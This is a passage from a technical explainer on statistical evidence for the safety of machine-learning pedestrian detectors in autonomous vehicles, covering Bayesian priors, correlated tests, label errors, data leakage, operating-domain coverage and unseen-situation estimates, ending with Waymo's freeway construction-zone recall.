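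The first month has no earlier driving to support it, so its worst-case chance of an accident is 20%, twice what the decision maker wanted. That month needs some other protection, such as a safety driver. The worst-case chance of an accident at some point in the programme is also about 20%, however the company divides the programme into stages. Staging helps because, if the doubt proves justified, the accident is likely to happen while few cars are on the road, and the company can then stop.

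Fleet growth also shortens the period that the evidence covers. In another example, five vehicles operate in a restricted environment for two years, and the assessor's prior confidence supports five times as much future operation. That is enough for the same five vehicles to continue for ten years, but it lasts only about ten months if the company adds ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year extends the minimum period to 15.4 months.

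Under this method, a single accident removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 10⁵ kilometres should cause alarm if the target is less than one serious accident in 10⁸. But even an acceptably safe fleet will have an accident if it drives far enough, and the method doesn't cover the period in which the first few occur. It also assumes that the vehicle and its use stay the same, so a new software version or a new city requires an extended form of CBI.

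### Justifying prior confidence in a learned function

All these savings depend on the prior confidence, which is hard to justify for a learned function. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) write that finding support for strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem". Without a detailed specification, engineers can't check a learned function as they would conventional software. Even conventional checks can miss serious faults. Bishop and colleagues cite early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

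Zhao and colleagues suggest using the track record of similar systems that passed the same checks, measured by the share that proved as good as expected in operation. For the invented detector, the company would need about 300,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% classical confidence that one earlier release met the goal of one in 100,000. That is ten times the test that it hopes to shorten. A large fleet could supply these encounters, but a first product has no such history. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* suggests using theoretical bounds on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. The company would still have to show that such a bound is tight enough to support a rate of one in 100,000.

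Evidence can also come from expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to obtain it and repeating the calculation with other values if experts could reasonably disagree. In the invented case, lowering the prior confidence from 80% to 50% nearly doubles the amount of testing needed.

The main reply to the objection is to base the prior on something simpler than the learned function. Many developers add a safety monitor, which can stop the car and need not use machine learning. A program that brakes when lidar shows the car approaching a fixed obstacle too fast is simple in principle, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include one for this arrangement, with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour.

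Bishop and colleagues find the reply plausible for a lorry in a mine or a crane in a factory, where the surroundings are simple and frequent stops are acceptable. They do not think it works yet for cars sold to the public, because dangerous situations in traffic can be hard to recognise and escape, and a car that brakes whenever it is unsure would be too slow to be useful. Popov and colleagues also note that no existing safety concept guarantees that accidents won't happen. The monitor's success rate also depends on which errors the learned function makes, so a developer can't measure it once and apply the result to another car.

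The invented company's claim is about the detector alone, so even strong evidence that the monitor works can't justify prior confidence in that claim. If the evidence about the detector supports less than about 56% confidence in the goal of one in 100,000, CBI requires more miss-free encounters than the classical test.

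## Checking that the test record can bear the calculation

The classical and Bayesian calculations both start from the number of encounters the company tested and the number the detector missed. Both assume that the encounters are independent, that the count of misses is complete and that the recordings are new to the detector. If one of these assumptions is false, the record may not show it, and the company then reports a bound that the record doesn't support.

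### Frames and encounters that belong together

Suppose the company tests 29,960 frames instead of 29,960 encounters, and the frames come in clips of 30. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next, because clothing, light and background have hardly changed. Thirty such frames contain less information than thirty frames from different streets.

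Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each clip has m frames and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames in the same clip, the design effect is

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and the effective sample size is n / D. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, D is 15.5, so the 29,960 frames carry as much information as about 1,930 independent ones. If the detector misses nobody, the record supports a limit of 3.00 / 1,930, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³ misses per frame, instead of 10⁻⁴.

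The formula comes from the variance of an estimated rate, so it isn't exact for a test that allows no misses, but it is conservative. Among all patterns of misses with this correlation, it corresponds to the one that a test is least likely to reveal, in which each affected clip contains 15 or 16 missed frames. A bigger difficulty is that a clean record has no misses from which to estimate ρ. The company has to either estimate ρ from development recordings that do contain misses or assume that it is 1. If it assumes that ρ is 1, each clip counts as a single trial and the limit rises to 3 × 10⁻³.

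The choice of unit can decide whether a dataset supports any conclusion. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether lidar detectors keep their share of false detections below a limit when conditions change, for example from clear weather to rain. They used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when every frame was counted as independent, but only five did when each recorded sequence was counted as one unit. The 6,019 nuScenes frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, while even a limit of 1% requires at least 299 independent units to set the detector's threshold and another 368 to test it. Patel and Jung treat the sequence as the right unit unless somebody shows that the frames are independent. They add that even this may count too many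 independent units, because several scenes can come from one drive.

Counting encounters instead of frames therefore removes much but not all of the problem. At two encounters per hour, a ten-hour recording day yields 20 encounters, all recorded by the same car in similar weather. If the correlation within a day is only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the zero-miss test needs about 58,400 encounters. With five encounters from each day, it needs about 36,000, so the company gains more by recording on more days than by recording longer each day.

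To find out which groupings matter, the company can resample its development recordings. It draws whole drives at random, with replacement, until it has as many drives as before, counts the misses, and repeats this several thousand times. Suppose the recordings contain 40 misses. If misses were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. If the resampled counts have a standard deviation of 9, the design effect is 9² / 40, or about 2. The company then repeats the procedure with whole streets and whole days. If resampling by street gives a standard deviation of 13, the design effect is 4.2 and the test needs about 127,000 encounters. The company should use the largest design effect, because a confusing shop window can cause misses on many drives. The estimate is unreliable if the recordings cover only a handful of streets. Resampling the final record would not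 help, because a record without misses produces only resamples without misses.

### Clean results that lower confidence

An assessor may suspect a correlation without being able to estimate it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what such an assessor can still claim. They use a model that J. Klotz published in 1973, a Markov chain in which the chance of a failure depends only on the previous outcome. Let x be the overall miss rate and λ the probability that a miss follows a miss. If λ equals x, the encounters are independent; if λ is larger, misses cluster. The probability of n encounters without a miss is

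(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ is 0.5, misses come in runs of two on average, and a clean test has to be about twice as long as under independence. If λ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the probability is 1 − x, however long the test is. A detector that misses slightly more than one encounter in 10,000 then passes with a probability of almost 0.9999. This extreme case can arise in practice if the encounters are all easy ones or if a fault in the test software keeps it from registering misses.

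Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, combines this model with the two-point priors of CBI. The assessor states one more belief, the probability φ that outcomes are positively correlated. The worst-case prior puts all of φ on a detector just above the claimed bound p, in a test with λ = 1. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the confidence after n clean encounters is approximately

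θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)].

The table applies this to the invented detector, again with 80% prior confidence in the goal of one miss in 100,000.

| Encounters without a miss | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 3% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,300 | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| 51,400 | 99.8% | 98% | 94% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 92% | 78% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 35% | 15% |
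| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Confidence rises at first because a bad detector with independent misses would rarely pass. It falls later because even a detector that exactly meets its goal would probably miss at least one person in a million encounters, whereas a broken test would still show no misses. With 3% doubt, confidence never reaches 95%. In the paper's example of 100,000 clean tests with the same goal, a doubt of 0.35% raises the 99% bound on the failure rate from 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.1.

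For driving, Salako and Zhao use a bound of 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰. Here too, miles without a fatal event eventually lower confidence, but the decline starts late because such events are so rare. With 90% prior confidence in the goal and 1% doubt, the formula gives a peak of 98.8% after about 680 million miles, and confidence drops below 95% only after more than 15 billion. The limit that doubt places on confidence matters sooner than this decline, since a 5% doubt keeps confidence below 95% at any mileage.

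A few failures can rescue the argument. A perfectly correlated test would have produced either all successes or all failures, so a single failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty, although this takes much more driving, and more still if the failures occurred one after another. However, if the doubt is at least as large as the prior confidence in the goal, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence permanently at zero.

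The collapse in the table looks worse than it is because it depends on a worst-case prior, in which no detector is better than the goal. An assessor who could also justify a 10% chance that the miss rate is at most one in a million would still have 79% confidence after a million clean encounters, despite the 1% doubt. But the doubt is reasonable, and the company can reduce it directly, for example by deliberately deleting pedestrians from the detector's output and checking that the test software counts every deletion as a miss.

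In the Klotz model, only the previous encounter matters, so it can't represent a street that causes misses every week. The company therefore still needs to group its data by street and day. Salako and Muhammad ran a similar check for a driving monitor, with separate states for missed hazards and false alarms. Confidence was again highest when they assumed independence, and the worst-case confidence fell as the assessor became less certain of it.

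### Misses that the labels hide

The test counts a miss when the labels contain a pedestrian and the detector's output doesn't. If the detector finds someone the labels omit, the result looks like a false alarm, and an engineer who reviews it can add the label. If a label marks a poster as a person, the detector seems to have missed someone, and an engineer will probably review that too. But if the labels and the detector omit the same person, there is no disagreement to review. Correcting labels only where they disagree with the detector therefore improves its measured performance while leaving these shared misses uncounted.

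Public driving datasets have label error rates far above one in 10,000. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets in several rounds, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then searched some of the images for objects missing from the original or the new labels. In the original datasets, 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes had no label. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled, and many of the missing objects are small. For clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels tall, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. After relabelling, 11.6% of all visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes still had no label.

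Labels can also be in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that some boxes in two other datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, don't match where a moving object was at the stated time. The invented claim allows an error of half a metre, which someone running at five metres per second covers in a tenth of a second.

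In an earlier study of pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled a part of KITTI that had 896 pedestrian labels. They found that between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had a missing or badly placed label, depending on how small or doubtful a pedestrian they counted. A check of 200 images suggested that their own, much more careful labels still missed about 0.5% of pedestrians, which is 50 times the invented target.

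This comparison alone doesn't show whether the labels are good enough, because that also depends on s, the share of the detector's misses that the labels also omit. Suppose the labels omit 0.5% of encounters. If the detector misses the person in one in 50 of these encounters, the hidden misses come to one in 10,000 encounters overall, which is the whole allowance. If label errors were independent of the detector's errors, s would be only 0.005, and a test 0.5% longer would make up for the hidden misses. In general, the test counts only 1 − s of the misses, so a clean test needs 29,960 / (1 − s) encounters. With s = 0.5, that is about 59,900.

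A high value of s is likely when one neural network proposes the labels for testing another. Both may fail on a child half hidden behind a van at dusk, especially if they share training data. The search for label errors has the same weakness. In the 2025 work, Penquitt and colleagues used two detectors to look for 330 known label errors. One found at most 186 and the other at most 260. Under looser criteria, as many as 66% remained undetected, mainly because the detectors had proposed no box for those people. Human review of proposals doesn't fully solve this, since reviewers can't correct a box they aren't shown. They may also lean towards the class the system suggests. In the 2026 work, this effect was about six percentage points for Cityscapes and absent for KITTI.

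Some figures have no clear label, such as a distant shape that could be a person or a post. In the 2025 work, raising the required probability that a figure was a pedestrian from 50% to 80% reduced the number of overlooked pedestrians from 228 to 97. The company therefore has to set its labelling rule before the test, and it should report the result with the disputed figures counted both ways. For a safety monitor, the correct label can be even harder to establish. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to simulate what would have happened without it. Their confidence calculations don't include the uncertainty in such labels.

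An audit has to start from the raw recordings, because a list of labels doesn't show which ones are missing. New annotators search randomly chosen stretches of driving without seeing the existing labels or the detector's output. They can use lidar data and later frames, where the pedestrian is closer. This search gives the overall rate of missing labels, but it finds hidden misses slowly. To show directly that these occur in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, the annotators would have to search about 300,000.

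Estimating s takes much less work. The company can stage encounters with people whose positions it records by satellite navigation, pick out 59 people whom the detector missed, and send those recordings through the normal labelling process. If the labels include all 59, s is at most 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Splitting the 5% risk between the audit and the main test raises the numbers needed to 72 people in the audit and about 38,800 encounters in the main test. The staged misses also have to resemble those on the road, and whether they do remains a matter of judgement.

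### Tuning against the test set

A test set can be overused even if its labels are perfect. Suppose the invented detector misses nine of 29,960 encounters. The engineers study the nine recordings, add similar images to the training data and repeat the test until the detector misses none. If each of the nine misses had its own rare cause, the detector may still miss about three in every 10,000 new encounters. The 5% risk in the calculation applies only to a detector that the company chose without knowing how it would perform on these recordings.

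If the engineers learn only that a version failed, the company can correct for repeated attempts by dividing the 5% risk among the attempts. For up to ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and the zero-miss test grows from 29,960 to about 53,000 encounters. This works even if the engineers change the detector after every failure, because they don't know which recordings to adapt it to. Once they see the recordings, or even the number of misses, this correction no longer guarantees the stated confidence.

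A held-back test set makes such limits enforceable. A separate group keeps the recordings, runs the test and reports only whether the detector passed. If the engineers need to understand a failure, the group releases the recordings for development and replaces them with new ones.

The group should also keep a log of every run, with the date, the exact software version, who requested the run and what they learned from it. The log should include later changes to the labels, the detection threshold or the list of excluded encounters, since any of these can turn a failed test into a passed one. An assessor can then count the attempts. Without a log, the company can't show that a clean result came from the first attempt.

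### Training drives that leak into the test

A detector's first test result can also be too favorable if the test recordings resemble its training data too closely. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) gives the simplest case, in which one of two consecutive frames from the same drive is in the training set and the other is in the test set. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 lists such pairs as a lack of independence. Their own results show how leakage can make a check look more successful than it is. When they split nuScenes frames at random, none of 112 thresholds failed in the conditions they were chosen for, but five of 113 failed when whole sequences were kept together.

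Putting different drives in the training and test sets is not enough if the drives follow the same streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) finds that 89.6% of the test samples in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, lie within four metres of a training sample. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) describes the same problem in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 for software that draws a road map from camera images. Such software can do well by recognising where it is. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when the training and test areas were geographically separate.

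A pedestrian detector probably gains less than mapping software does from being trained on the street where it is tested, because the pedestrians change. But it may learn that a particular statue isn't a person, which won't help it on another street. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that leakage may make the measured performance unreliable even if it doesn't change which model is chosen as best. An unchanged choice of model does little to support a claim about an absolute rate, because that claim depends on the measured performance.

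Developers can find leaks by comparing positions and recording times, or by computing a perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar when two images look alike. They can fix leaks by assigning whole drives, days and areas to either training or testing before extracting frames. Some overlap remains at the borders between areas. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, removing all test samples within 60 metres of a training sample changed the scores by at most half a point, so in that case the geographical split had already removed most of the leakage's effect on the scores.

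The test streets don't always have to differ from the training streets, however. If the invented car will drive only on the streets where the company collected its training data, a test on those streets is fair, provided that the days and the pedestrians are new. But if the car will also drive on unfamiliar streets, the share of test encounters on such streets needs to match the share in use, just as the share of night driving does.

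## Showing that the tests cover the operating conditions

Besides night driving and unfamiliar streets, the weather, the type of road and the kind of road user can also change a detector's miss rate. To compare its tests with future driving, the invented company divides the ODD into situations, such as "wet road, night, adult on foot", and assumes that the miss rate is roughly constant within each.

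The company then has to show that it tested every situation and that the mix of situations in the test matches the mix in use. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) calls these properties completeness and representativeness, following the European aviation regulator EASA, and finds that most existing work addresses only completeness. A test can have either property without the other. A test with one encounter in every situation is complete, but it gives a snowstorm the same weight as a sunny afternoon. A month of ordinary driving in July may be representative of July driving but include no snow.

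### Weighting situations by their share of use

If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all encounters and the detector misses a share pᵢ of them, the overall miss rate is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

The table applies this to the invented detector and splits its day and night driving into dry and wet.

| Situation | Share of use | Misses per 10,000 encounters there | Contribution to the overall rate | Clean encounters needed |
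|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 0.4 | 0.28 | 20,970 |
| Wet day | 20% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5,992 |
| Dry night | 7% | 2 | 0.14 | 2,097 |
| Wet night | 3% | 12 | 0.36 | 899 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.95 | 29,958 |

Wet nights make up 3% of the encounters but 38% of the misses. If their true share is 6%, and the share of dry days is 3 percentage points lower, the overall rate rises to 1.3 and the claim fails. The company therefore has to defend the shares as well as the test results. It can estimate the shares from unlabelled recordings, because nobody has to mark the pedestrians to find out how often the car drives on wet nights.

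The last column multiplies each share by 29,956, the length of the zero-miss test. If the company tests at least that many encounters in each situation and the detector misses none, the overall claim holds with 95% confidence, however the detector's misses in use are spread across the situations. Extra encounters in one situation can't make up for a shortage in another. Suppose 30% of encounters in use happen at night, but only 2% of the encounters in a 29,960-encounter test with no misses did. Those roughly 600 night encounters are compatible with a rate of one miss in 200 at night, which alone would add 15 misses per 10,000 encounters overall.

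A balanced test set has the opposite problem, too few daytime tests. If the company splits the 29,960 encounters evenly between day and night and 90% of use is by day, a result with no misses supports only the weaker claim of at most 1.8 misses per 10,000. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that such balance is common in training data because developers want a network to perform well on every category.

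They also show how to carry uncertainty about both quantities into the overall estimate. If V stands for variance, the variance of the overall rate is

sum over i of [wᵢ²V(pᵢ) + pᵢ²V(wᵢ) + V(wᵢ)V(pᵢ)].

The formula treats all the estimates as independent, which can't be exactly true of the shares because they have to add up to 100%. But the formula still shows that an uncertain share matters most where the miss rate is high.

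Their running example classifies points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. Many cells contain no data, so their correct labels are unknown. They label these cells by a majority vote of the network's own predictions, assuming the network does better than random guessing. A pedestrian detector that never recognises people lying in the road would pass such a vote, because its consistent wrong answer would be treated as correct.

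### The cost of finer division

The company may want to show that the system misses at most one encounter in 10,000 in every situation. The claim would then be true for any mix of these situations, and the company would no longer have to justify the share it assigns to each one. With eight situations, this takes 8 × 29,956, or about 240,000, encounters without a miss, at 95% confidence for each situation.

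That number is enough if the company releases the detector only when all eight tests are clean, because a detector that exceeds the limit in even one situation has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But the company may prefer to release it in whichever situations it passes. If the detector slightly exceeds the limit in all eight, the chance that at least one test is clean by luck is about 34%. To have 95% confidence that all the resulting claims hold, the company can allow each test one-eighth of the 5% risk. Each situation then needs 50,750 encounters, for a total of about 406,000.

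Collecting rare situations through ordinary driving takes a long time. If wet nights make up 3% of encounters, collecting 29,956 of them takes about a million encounters, or 500,000 hours of driving. Eight situations are also very few. Five kinds of weather, three of light, four of road and five of road user give 300 combinations, which would need about nine million clean encounters. Each further yes/no attribute doubles the number of combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concludes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and looks for richer ways to describe an ODD than a tree of categories.

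Engineers can reduce the number of combinations to test by leaving out impossible ones and grouping similar ones. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends grouping before any further analysis, but warns that it must not hide distinctions that matter for safety. A group called "poor visibility", for instance, would let good results in drizzle hide bad ones in fog. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) divides the ODD of a shunting locomotive into small sections and simplifies everything on the track to cubes of various sizes. Testing with cubes is a sensible way to find out how small an obstacle the system can handle, but it can't show whether a camera detector recognises a crouching child.

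The company can also set different limits for different conditions. A limit of ten misses per 10,000 on wet nights uses only 0.3 of the one miss per 10,000 allowed overall, and testing it takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000. People who walk in the rain at night would then face up to ten times the risk that the overall limit suggests, and statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable.

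### Opinions built from counts

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp keep a separate estimate for each situation and record how much evidence supports it. They use subjective logic, a calculus that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2),

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to one. The 2 is the weight of the prior. The expected success rate is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty. With the usual base rate of 0.5, it equals the mean of a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior.

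They first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates and stayed less certain in rare situations. The simulated data followed the method's own assumptions, so this confirms little more than that the arithmetic is correct.

The experiment on real images is more informative. Herd, Kelly and Trapp trained a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images, and tested it on its 10,000 validation images. They sorted these images by weather and time of day and counted each labelled person as one trial.

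| Situation | People found | People missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 masks the failure in fog. Herd, Kelly and Trapp treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a gap in the data, which would justify more testing there or a restriction on driving. But the evidence of a real weakness is stronger than this treatment implies. If the 22 outcomes were independent, a detector with a recall of 65% would find five or fewer people in less than one in 10,000 such samples. However, one foggy image can contain several people, so the effective number of trials may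 be much smaller than 22.

They then combined the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often it occurs. Its expected recall is again 0.653, but its uncertainty is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value. By the formula above, that uncertainty corresponds to a sample of about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. A 95% interval around the recall would widen from about ±0.6 to ±2.8 percentage points.

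Herd, Kelly and Trapp conclude that the pooled estimate may be overconfident, which is true if the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in the dataset. But if the images were an independent random sample of future driving, the narrow pooled interval would be correct for the average, even though it does not show the differences between situations. Part of the increase in uncertainty comes from the method, which gives each situation its own prior weight of two. Dividing the same data more finely therefore raises the average uncertainty roughly in proportion to the number of situations, even if the new distinctions have no effect on recall.

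The expected recall didn't change because the weights were the frequencies in the dataset. Weights from an operational profile could change it a lot. On a hypothetical route with 50% of encounters in clear daylight, 40% on rainy nights and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk, the same detector would have an expected recall of 0.58.

The prior matters where data are scarce. When Herd, Kelly and Trapp varied the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected recall rose from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn or dusk but changed by less than 0.001 in clear daylight. The validation set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method still gives an expected recall of 0.33 for that situation, which comes entirely from the prior.

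Mislabelled situations are a more serious threat. To simulate them, Herd, Kelly and Trapp moved up to half of the clear-daytime evidence into another situation. Results for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, but those for fog at dawn or dusk, which had far less, were sensitive to even small amounts. Moving just 1% of the clear-daytime evidence into the fog situation would raise its expected recall from 0.25 to 0.51. Herd, Kelly and Trapp write that uncertainty increases as more evidence moves, and that mislabelling therefore doesn't produce overconfident results. But their formula implies that uncertainty falls in the situation that receives the evidence. In this example it would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the detector would appear more capable and more thoroughly tested in fog than it is.

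The experiment also differs greatly from the invented claim because it counts people in single images, including distant and half-hidden ones. A recall of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the detector would miss a third of encounters. Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge that the method gives missing a nearby pedestrian the same weight as missing a distant one, and that failures may cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. They also assume that the list of situations is exhaustive, so the overall opinion doesn't cover conditions missing from the list.

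### What a coverage percentage measures

Developers often summarise completeness as a percentage. The simplest measure counts the attribute values that occur in the tests, such as rain, snow, night and cyclist. A test set can reach 100% on this measure without containing a cyclist on a snowy night. A stricter measure counts combinations of two or more values.

Covering combinations of attributes can also take very few tests. Ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 full combinations but only 180 pairs of values, and six well-chosen encounters can include every pair, giving 100% pairwise coverage. If a detector succeeded in all six, its miss rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, even if the company had drawn the encounters at random from the profile.

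Other measures use the network's internal activations. One example is the share of internal features that at least one test image activates above some threshold. Tests that leave a feature inactive may have missed a kind of input that the network treats differently. But an easy image can activate a feature that responds to legs, and the detector may still fail when only half a leg is visible. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, review newer methods that use the distribution of inputs to guide such tests towards realistic images. They find that all of these methods are designed to expose as many errors as possible rather than to estimate how often errors occur in use.

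A coverage percentage is the share of situations that have been tested. It isn't a failure probability, because it doesn't include how often each situation occurs or how often the detector fails there. If the company has tested 299 of 300 situations, its coverage is 99.7%, but the missing one could make up a millionth of all encounters or a fifth of them. The percentage also depends on how engineers divide the situations. If they split "rain" into light and heavy rain and have tested only light rain, coverage falls although neither the detector nor the tests have changed.

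*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) objects to using coverage as a reason to stop testing, in large part because the remaining risk is unknown even after full coverage. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily reduce that risk much. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults can improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

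Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. If the company discovers that its tests include no encounters with wheelchair users in the rain, it knows what to test next.

### Situations nobody has seen

The tests themselves can provide an estimate of how much is missing from the list. Suppose the company sorts 100,000 encounters into detailed kinds, such as "adult with a pram crossing a wet street at night", and 20 kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is

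20 / 100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Of the 100,000 encounters in the record, 20 were the only ones of their kind, so each of those would have been new to a tester who had seen all the others. The next encounter on the road is in almost the same position as any one of the recorded encounters compared with the rest, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is about 20 in 100,000.

If the company counts every encounter of an unseen kind as a miss, these misses alone come to twice the allowed rate. But the detector may recognise many of them. If it misses half, the misses reach the allowed rate, and if it misses one in 20, they reach a tenth of it. The record gives some evidence of how many it would miss. If the detector missed three of the 20 people whose kind occurred only once, the estimated rate of misses on unseen kinds is 3 in 100,000.

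Both estimates require recordings that are sampled at random from the operational profile and that the engineers haven't used for tuning. Under these conditions, the ordinary zero-miss test also accounts for rare kinds of situation, because they occur in the test as often as they do in use. The Good-Turing estimate matters most when the company adds up separate results for each situation, since that sum omits any situation that isn't on the list.

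The estimate is not a confidence bound. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n. For 100,000 encounters, the typical error is then 25 in 10,000, far larger than the estimate. A theorem quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) limits how far the unseen share can exceed its expected value under any distribution, but at 95% confidence the margin is 55 in 10,000. These worst cases involve many kinds that each occur about once. With only 20 kinds that occur once and five that occur twice, a standard large-sample formula gives an error of √(20 + 2 × 5) / 100,000, or about 0.55 in 10,000. On that calculation, the unseen share is probably above one in 10,000.

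The result also depends on how finely the company defines a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good-Turing idea from unseen states to states with too few observations. The paper applies it to data from wearable motion sensors, where adding body tilt and intensity of movement to the type of activity increased the number of observed states from 14 to 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five observations. This figure depends on the division as much as on the data, and the dataset was small. The calculation also understates the problem in one respect, because it used observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives unseen states a probability of zero. For a driving function, the company should define a kind before it counts, and choose distinctions that plausibly affect detection.

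Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explains that finding and fixing surprises during testing helps more when they come from a few kinds of event than when they come from very many. In both of Koopman's examples, a fleet encounters a dangerous surprise once in a million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. In one, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The fleet encounters each kind about ten times, and the engineers can fix them all. In the other, there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The fleet encounters only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

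Counting the kinds of surprise that occur exactly once can distinguish the two cases. With 100 kinds, there would almost certainly be none. With 100,000 kinds, there would be about 990, and the Good-Turing estimate would be one new kind of surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same as Koopman's figure. A company that keeps this count can therefore tell whether repairing failures one by one is making progress.

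It is plausible that traffic has so many kinds of surprise, because ordinary things combine in so many ways. Koopman doesn't prove it, and the slide that suggests it has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman contrasts a person leaning on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding one. The car should stop at the fixed sign and then drive on, but at the worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns it. Koopman's team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. In a list of attributes with "adult", "daylight" and "dry road", a worker in a yellow vest would have counted as an ordinary pedestrian.

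Since testing can't find every surprise, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends that cars also detect when they encounter one. Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants, whom a car can contact for help. But Koopman warns that learned functions tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not contact them.

### Construction zones on California's freeways

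Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but that figure excludes freeways. After the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its cars drove into closed construction zones. Federal records listed 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo told the federal safety regulator that its cars in Phoenix had failed to recognise ramp closure signs. It suspended freeway service on 19 May 2026, recalled about 4,000 vehicles and began restoring it on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

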